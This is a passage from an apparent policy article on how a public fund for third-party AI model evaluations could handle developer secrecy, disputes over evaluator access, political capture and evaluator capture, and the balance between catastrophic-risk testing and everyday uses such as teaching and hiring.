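Developers reasonably worry about secrecy. If the fund assigned a different evaluator each year, more outsiders would learn how each company works. More of them would also need access to models with their safeguards off, which a malicious employee could misuse. Anthropic has disclosed that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body check evaluators' security and revoke the status of any that mishandle information. For disputes over access, they borrow from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that their requests for a platform's data are necessary and proportionate and lets the company suggest an alternative. An arbitrator would make the final decision. Under the Illinois law, the developer can impose the security rules itself, and no arbitrator settles disputes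 between it and its auditor.

Uplift studies reveal little about how a model was built, so a fund that started with them would face fewer conflicts over trade secrets than one that started by examining developers' training methods.

### Who might capture the fund

Politicians could still interfere even if companies had no role in managing the fund. The FRONTIER Act would give licensing to the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre. In June, the administration stopped that centre from publishing its assessments of models. An evaluator that embarrassed the White House could fear losing its licence even if no developer had complained. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the designation body from political shifts, and note that it doesn't have to be part of the government.

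Evaluators could also capture the fund, since they would know more about the tests than the officials buying them and would benefit from a longer list of required tests. The designation body would randomly check finished work, which would help with sloppy evaluations but less with unnecessary ones, because a careful study of an unimportant question would pass.

People would also fight over what to study. Kalkar and colleagues think that current laws focus too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday uses such as teaching and hiring, and they want the fund to cover both. A fund that broad might spend very little on weapons trials, which are expensive and may find nothing. Reserving a fixed share for these trials by law would be safer, but legislators would then have to decide in advance how much misuse matters compared with other problems with AI.
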